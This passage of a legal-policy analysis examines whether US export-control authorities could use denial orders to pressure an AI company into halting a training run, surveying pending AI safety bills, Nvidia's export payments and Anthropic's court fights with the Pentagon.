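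BIS would have similar trouble entering the data centre. Without the company's consent, it would normally need a warrant, and a judge would expect evidence of an export violation. Its checks on goods after shipment apply abroad, so BIS could inspect the company's chips in Norway more easily than the chips in Texas that it wanted idle.

The official could avoid most of this with a settlement in which the company agrees to keep the logs, hand them over every week and let inspectors in. Failing to keep or report records required by an order is itself a violation, so BIS would not have to argue about relevance each time. The settlement should also require the company to certify that it has stopped training. A company must correct its earlier statements to BIS when its intentions change, as well as when the facts do, so one that certified a halt in March and decided in May to restart in June would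 have to tell BIS in May.

BIS agents, who have 26 cases each, are a poor choice for checking a halt. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing centre that examined Fable 5's safeguards, has more of the right skills. An outside auditor could also do the work, and one who already knew the company's systems could check a halt much sooner than a new team could. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force on AI has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

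People in the industry seem to think the tools for checking that a halt is kept are unfinished. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement in July asking the government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. A single cooperating company would be easier to monitor than a whole industry, but a company that stopped only under threat might not cooperate for long.

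### Nvidia's payments for permission to export

The US government has already traded export permission for something unrelated to the export's security risks. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chips sold there, and the Commerce Department began to issue licences. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation setting out the payment.

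In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 per cent share of the sales. The government then changed how it would collect the money. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips imported into the United States. Chips made in Taiwan and bound for China had to pass through the United States for testing, so the tariff applied to them.

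Lawyers raised two main objections to the 2025 deal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court relied on that ban to strike down a harbour charge on exporters. ECRA also forbids charging a fee for a licence application. The government could answer that the companies had agreed to pay, although an agreement made to get a licence is not entirely voluntary. Charging a tariff on imports avoided the constitutional problem, though critics could still call it an export tax collected on import. Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue, because the deal reopened a valuable market.

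A halt to training involves no payment, so neither objection applies directly, but the critics' broader complaint still does. They argue that a payment to the Treasury doesn't make a dangerous chip safer to sell to China, and that the government has no security reason to demand money for a chip that is safe enough to sell. The AI company could similarly ask why stopping an unrelated training run in Texas makes it acceptable for its foreign engineers to read the weights.

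BIS's January 2026 licensing rule for the H200 is a better precedent for the official because it attached a condition about the domestic market to an export licence. Exporters had to show that sales to China would not reduce supply to American customers, and the rule capped those sales at half the volume sold in the United States. But BIS was still regulating an effect of the exports, and a training run in Texas is not such an effect.

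### Who should have the power to stop a model

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any that fail safety tests. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. Amodei would limit the power to those four risks as one safeguard against favouritism, so that an official could not block a model because its developer had displeased the White House. Amodei says stronger measures may be needed if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but is not asking for them yet.

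Anthropic's later lobbying has made some safety advocates question how much power the company really wants the government to have. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the draft's threshold as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same figures to define catastrophic risk, so the threshold alone doesn't make Anthropic's draft weaker.

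The R Street Institute is more worried about the government, warning that the June order created a standing tool that this administration or a later one could use against "any lab, model, or company that becomes inconvenient". That warning would apply even more strongly to a halt demand. In June, officials could point to a jailbreak that outsiders could examine, but a judgement that an unfinished model is too dangerous would rest on evidence that few people outside the company had seen.

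R Street also accuses the administration of contradicting itself. It reads Trump's executive order on voluntary testing, signed ten days before the letter, as prohibiting mandatory licensing or pre-clearance. The law firm HSF Kramer reads it as saying only that the order itself creates no such requirement. That reading leaves BIS's existing powers intact, but an official who demanded a halt would still go well beyond the President's stated policy and would be wise to get approval first.

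Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the standards and the process, but leaves open whether frontier AI should need a licence at all. The case for a statute is stronger for a halt to training than it was for the June order, because export law has no limit, test or means of checking for such a halt, and the official would have to invent all three.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Three proposals in Congress would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous frontier models, according to Hashim and colleagues. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

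| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House on 23 July, since revised | The July version would let Commerce suspend a model's development |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Developers would need approval to release a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in the House | Commerce could limit the growth of capabilities and issue emergency halting orders |

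Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act with four other members from both parties. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, that version included a power to suspend a model's "development or deployment". Development presumably includes training, so Commerce could have stopped a training run in Texas without mentioning exports. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

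Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system for advanced models, according to an announcement that Targeted News Service carried on 3 December. A company would need approval before releasing a model, which is close to what Amodei asked for in June. The requirement might discourage a company from training a model it expected the government to reject, but it would not stop a company that wanted the model for its own research.

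The SAFE AI Act deals with that case. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally. CAISI could make a company "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or limit the inputs to model development, which could include computing power. It could also require a set amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

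Most of the act would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it on 1 March 2027, CAISI could not set limits on growth until September 2028. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power to order a halt almost at once. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs, one of the sponsors, as saying that this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". To stop a training run in Texas, the Secretary would have to show that an unfinished model already met that description, which might be difficult if the concern was what the model would be able to do six months later.

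Congress has little time to pass any of these three bills in 2026. Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and the other two bills have none.

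## How a company could contest the order in court

Until Congress passes such a law, BIS would have to defend its order under ECRA, and the AI company could challenge it only with the few kinds of claim that ECRA does not bar.

### What a court can review

Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. They can't use it here, because the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section exempts BIS's work under ECRA from the APA's provisions on court review, rule-making and hearings. Congress made an exception for civil penalties, but it restores only the agency hearing, not the right to go to court afterwards.

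The section does not bar all lawsuits. Congress had explicitly barred review of some decisions in the older export statute, which, as then codified, provided that the Secretary's decision on an appeal over a refused licence "shall be final and is not subject to judicial review". ECRA has no such sentence about denial orders, so the company could still claim that BIS had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers (an *ultra vires* claim).

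An *ultra vires* claim is very hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass. The company must show that the agency exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. A plausible argument that BIS misread ECRA would not be enough.

Before 2018, the equivalent section, *Administrative procedure and judicial review* (2002), let the target of a temporary denial order appeal to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, after losing inside the agency. The court could vacate an arbitrary order. Congress later removed the appeal and cut "and judicial review" from the title.

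Today the company would sue in federal district court, and a San Francisco company could sue in the Northern District of California. It would ask the judge to stop officials from enforcing the order. It probably could not recover its lost sales even if it won, because the government is generally immune from such claims.

The company could sue on the day the order arrived. BIS would ask the judge to wait for the internal appeal, which should take about three weeks, and the judge might agree to wait on the statutory questions. A free speech claim is more urgent, and the company might be able to bring one as soon as an official threatened to sign the order.

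### Past challenges to export sanctions

Courts have ruled on too few denial orders for anyone to calculate meaningfully how often they defer to BIS. The results in related cases are mixed.

An exporter won in *Dart v. United States* (1988). An administrative law judge had cleared the exporter, but a Commerce official reversed that decision and imposed penalties. Although the statute at the time made the official's decision final, the D.C. Circuit held that the statute let the official affirm, modify or vacate the judge's decision but not reverse it.

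The government won two cases in the same court in 2022. FedEx argued that BIS had no power to hold it liable for carrying packages when it did not know they broke the export rules. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, asked the court to suspend its Entity List listing. Both companies had to argue that the government had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal authority, because they could not sue under the APA.

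Companies have had more success challenging procedure. In *Ralls* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company should have seen the unclassified evidence before the President made it give up wind farms near a Navy site. The court reached a similar conclusion in August 2026 about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company", but left the label in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure. An AI company that won on the same ground might stay under the denial order while BIS gave it the hearing it should have had earlier.

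### Whether BIS can cut off a whole company

BIS's regulation lets it deny export privileges to a "person", which includes a company. The statute's enforcement section authorizes BIS to "inspect, search, detain, seize, or issue temporary denial orders with respect to items".

The company would argue that the power to issue temporary denial orders covers only particular things, such as the restricted weights or a crate of chips. The neighbouring verbs in the statute support that reading, since BIS seizes goods rather than companies. The statute's history also supports it, because the pre-2018 law allowed temporary orders denying export privileges "to a person", and Congress chose different words when it replaced that law.

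BIS could point to another part of ECRA, which forbids anyone to take an action that a temporary denial order prohibits. This suggests that Congress had the existing kind of order in mind. BIS could also cite its general power to "issue orders". It could add that an order covering everything the company exports is still, read literally, an order about items.

BIS would also rely on a clause in the U.S. Code's *Authority and Administration of Controls* that kept existing export rules in force when Congress passed ECRA. The present regulation dates to 1996, according to the eCFR, and its text covers orders issued since July 1985. The company could reply that Congress cannot have approved all of the rule in 2018 because BIS changed it in 2023. But that change concerned year-long renewals, and BIS was denying privileges to whole companies long before then.

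BIS would probably win, because the *ultra vires* test is so hard for a challenger to meet. Even if BIS lost, it could sign a new order the next day that listed the company's weights, software and chips as the items it covers.

A more modest argument might achieve more for the company. The items an order covers must be "subject to controls" under ECRA, and most of an AI company's software is on no control list. If a judge read "controls" to mean actual licence requirements, BIS could still stop the company from shipping advanced chips to China or showing the restricted weights to foreign engineers, but it could not stop the company from sending ordinary software to London. BIS would reply that everything within its jurisdiction is subject to some control, even if only the ten general prohibitions.

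### The missing hearing

ECRA requires BIS to give a company notice and the chance of a hearing before banning it from exporting as a civil penalty. A temporary denial order also bans exports, but BIS issues it without first offering either, so the company would argue that the order is in effect a civil penalty. It would quote the Quicksilver case, in which BIS described such orders as some of its most significant civil sanctions.

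This argument has the advantage of resting on a specific prohibition in the statute, which an *ultra vires* claim needs. The stakes are also higher than in the argument about items, because if BIS had to hold a full hearing first, a case could take a year or more, and the order would come too late to affect a training run that ends in six months.

The government would answer that a temporary order is preventive, that Congress mentioned such orders separately from penalties, and that the section on penalties does not limit "other administrative or judicial remedies". The company could reply that the quoted clause covers remedies "with respect to violations", and that the violation a temporary order is meant to prevent has not yet happened. That reply might not succeed, because Congress plainly expected BIS to have some way to issue these orders.

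The argument would get stronger with time. A judge could easily accept 180 days without a hearing as a precaution. But by a second or third renewal, the engineers would have been locked out of the weights for a long time, and the order would look much more like the penalty for which Congress required a hearing.

### Anthropic's suit against the Pentagon

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic has tried several of the remaining arguments. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

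Anthropic sued six days later in two courts, because Congress assigned challenges under one of the statutes exclusively to the D.C. Circuit. It claimed that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under the statutes.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record behind the government's actions as "slim". A four-page memo, written after two of the three actions, contained the whole rationale. It warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that the company could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

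Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority gave the Pentagon "more deference" because the case involved national security, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had filed a brief for Anthropic. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute was aimed at saboteurs, not at a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

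| Claim | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September | Open to a company under a denial order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation for speech | Won | Lost | Yes |
| Lack of due process | Won | Lost | Yes |
| Arbitrary or unlawful agency action | Won against the Pentagon and some other agencies | Lost | Not under the APA |
| *Ultra vires* | Lost | Not at issue | Yes, against BIS |

The last two rows are unfavorable to a company under a denial order. In California, Anthropic won a kind of claim that ECRA rules out, but lost its *ultra vires* claim, which is a kind ECRA leaves open. That loss may not mean much, since the claim concerned the President's directive and Judge Lin found that Anthropic had argued it only in passing. A company could still bring the two constitutional claims, but the courts disagreed about both.

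Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). The case was still open in mid-November.

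### Using an export order to stop training

A company that received a denial order along with a demand to stop training would argue that the export violation was a pretext, citing *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In that case, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said that a citizenship question on the census would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the evidence showed that he had wanted the question first and found the reason later. The Supreme Court sent the decision back to the department because agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions".

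Judge Lin relied on that case. She noted that the day after the designation became final, the Pentagon official who had written the memo emailed Anthropic to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The email suggests that the official did not believe Anthropic was about to sabotage the Pentagon's weapons.

An official who used an order to try to stop a training run in Texas would probably leave evidence of that purpose. The company cannot give in to a demand it has not received, so someone has to tell it that the order will be lifted if the run stops. A judge who read that message could easily infer the order's purpose.

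However, *Department of Commerce v. New York* was an APA case, so the company could not bring the same claim and would have to use the pretext as evidence for a different one. ECRA grants BIS its enforcement powers "in order to enforce" the export statute, so the company could argue that an order meant to stop training exceeds those powers. BIS would reply that foreign engineers really were opening the restricted weights, and that this reason is valid even if the official also had another. The Supreme Court said something similar in that 2019 case, when it accepted that political priorities often influence an agency's decisions.

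That reply would be good enough for the order's first few weeks, when the violations were recent. If the company locked out the engineers and the official still refused to lift the order until training stopped, BIS would have no reason left for the order except to stop the training, which it could not admit.

A judge might also forbid BIS to demand a halt to training but still let it enforce an ordinary denial order until the order expires. Judge Lin similarly struck down the government's measures but left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

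### Threats and retaliation

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing their other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment by using regulatory threats to suppress the NRA's speech.

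Offering to overlook export violations if a company halts training resembles the offer alleged in NRA v. Vullo, except that the official is targeting a training run rather than advocacy. The company could argue that writing and training a model is expression, citing rulings from the 1990s that treated encryption source code as speech. The government would answer that it objects to the company's use of 50,000 chips, not to anything the company says. Courts have not settled whether training counts as speech, so resting the case on that argument would be risky.

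An AI company would have a more conventional claim if it had publicly criticised the government. Under the test Judge Lin used, the company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government then has to prove that it would have taken the same action without the speech, not just that it could have.

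Anthropic met that test in California largely because of what officials had said. Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance", and the memo described its manner through the press as "increasingly hostile". The measures came the day after its chief executive explained his position in public. The D.C. Circuit agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but attributed the government's action to the company's refusal of a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

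Under either approach, a company that defied an "is informed" letter would have a harder case than Anthropic's, because it would have committed an actual violation, giving BIS a reason to act unrelated to speech. The company's best response would be to ask why BIS had never before issued such an order against a large American technology company. If other laboratories had broken similar rules and received only warning letters, the government would struggle to prove that it would have issued the order regardless of the company's speech.

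Remarks by other officials might also help the company's case. Rozenshtein, who filed a brief for Anthropic in the supply-chain case, reports that Hegseth publicly celebrated the Commerce Department's June letter as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove the company. But Hegseth did not send that letter, so a court might give his remark little weight in a case against Commerce.

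An official could avoid most of this by saying nothing about the company's opinions.

### Due process

The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away a protected interest. The government might first argue that exporting is not a protected interest. BIS calls it a privilege, and in 1904 the Supreme Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations.

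The company could invoke the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which protects a company when the government both damages its reputation and changes its legal status. A denial order does both, since BIS publishes it in the Federal Register and prohibits others from exporting to the company. Judge Lin applied the doctrine to Anthropic, which had lost its right to compete for federal work.

The company and the government would argue mostly about urgency. The government can act first and hold a hearing later if delay would defeat its purpose, as when it freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it. Model weights are even easier to move than money, and nobody can get them back from a server abroad. Judge Lin found no such urgency in the Pentagon's case, because the Pentagon controlled when it installed each new version of Claude. BIS has no similar control over files on the company's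 own computers.

BIS could add that the letter had already warned the company. The company would answer that the letter covered only one set of weights and did not warn that the company might lose all its exports.

BIS's internal appeal might hurt the company here, whether or not the company uses it. The D.C. Circuit held that Anthropic could no longer object to the lack of notice, because it had later put its case to the Pentagon and lost. A court might rule the same way against a company that appealed to BIS and lost, and it might fault a company that skipped the appeal for not trying it. The company could reply that the appeal covers only the evidence of an imminent violation, which gave the company no chance to object to the demand about training.

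Due process is therefore a weak defence against a first order that BIS signed while the engineers were still opening files. The defence would be stronger if the company had already stopped the engineers, because BIS could then have heard from the company before signing the order without risking anything.

### How long relief would take

Anthropic's two cases suggest how quickly a famous AI company can expect a ruling. It filed both on 9 March 2026. The California court suspended the measures after 17 days. After 30 days, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend them. The table applies the same intervals to an order that takes effect on 1 March 2027 and expires on 28 August.

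| Step in Anthropic's cases | Days after filing | If the company sues on 8 March 2027 | If it sues on 30 March, after an internal appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| California court suspends the measures | 17 | 25 March | 16 April |
| D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend them | 30 | 7 April | 29 April |
| California court gives judgment | 171 | 26 August | 17 September |
| D.C. Circuit gives judgment | 200 | 24 September | 16 October |

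A company that sued promptly and won an early suspension would have spent 24 days under the order, losing about $1.6 billion in foreign sales at the earlier example's rate of $68 million a day. If the judge refused to suspend the order, the earliest full judgment would come two days before the order expired, after losses of about $12 billion. Both of Anthropic's cases moved quickly by federal court standards. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the D.C. Circuit had agreed to expedite the case before it.

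A company's challenge therefore depends almost entirely on whether it can get the order suspended in the first few weeks. In deciding whether to suspend an order, a judge considers whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money cannot repair later, and where the public interest lies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit accepted in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm". But the court gave more weight to the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, and described what Anthropic faced as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

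A company under a denial order could argue that its losses were not contained and that the case did not involve the military's own equipment. Because ECRA does not require challenges to go to the D.C. Circuit, the company could also file in California, where Anthropic won. The government would appeal any suspension and ask to keep the order in force during the appeal.

If the order expired before judgment, the case would not necessarily end. Federal courts can decide a dispute that is likely to recur and always ends before they can rule. A renewable 180-day order fits that description fairly well. A ruling would not bring back customers the company had already lost, but it might stop BIS from issuing another order.

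### Why companies settle instead

Most companies accused of export violations never go to court. The order stays in force while they sue, they can't recover their losses, and BIS may still be free to issue a better-drafted order if they win. They also need BIS's goodwill afterwards. A company with data centres abroad may apply to BIS for dozens of chip licences, and BIS can delay an application without giving a reason.

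Anthropic's conduct in 2026 shows how a company might choose between suing and negotiating. It sued the Pentagon within a week but obeyed the Commerce Department's June letter and negotiated. The Pentagon had cut it off permanently, while Commerce was willing to talk. Rozenshtein also thought the Pentagon's supply-chain label had a weaker legal basis than Commerce's export letter. Negotiating was about as fast as going to court, since Commerce withdrew its restrictions after 18 days and the California injunction had taken 17.

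A demand to stop training would give an AI company more reason than usual to sue. Applied Materials could settle by paying money and accepting audits and go on making the same machines, but an AI company that settled would have to give up its next model. It could also keep training during the lawsuit, as it could in a penalty case.
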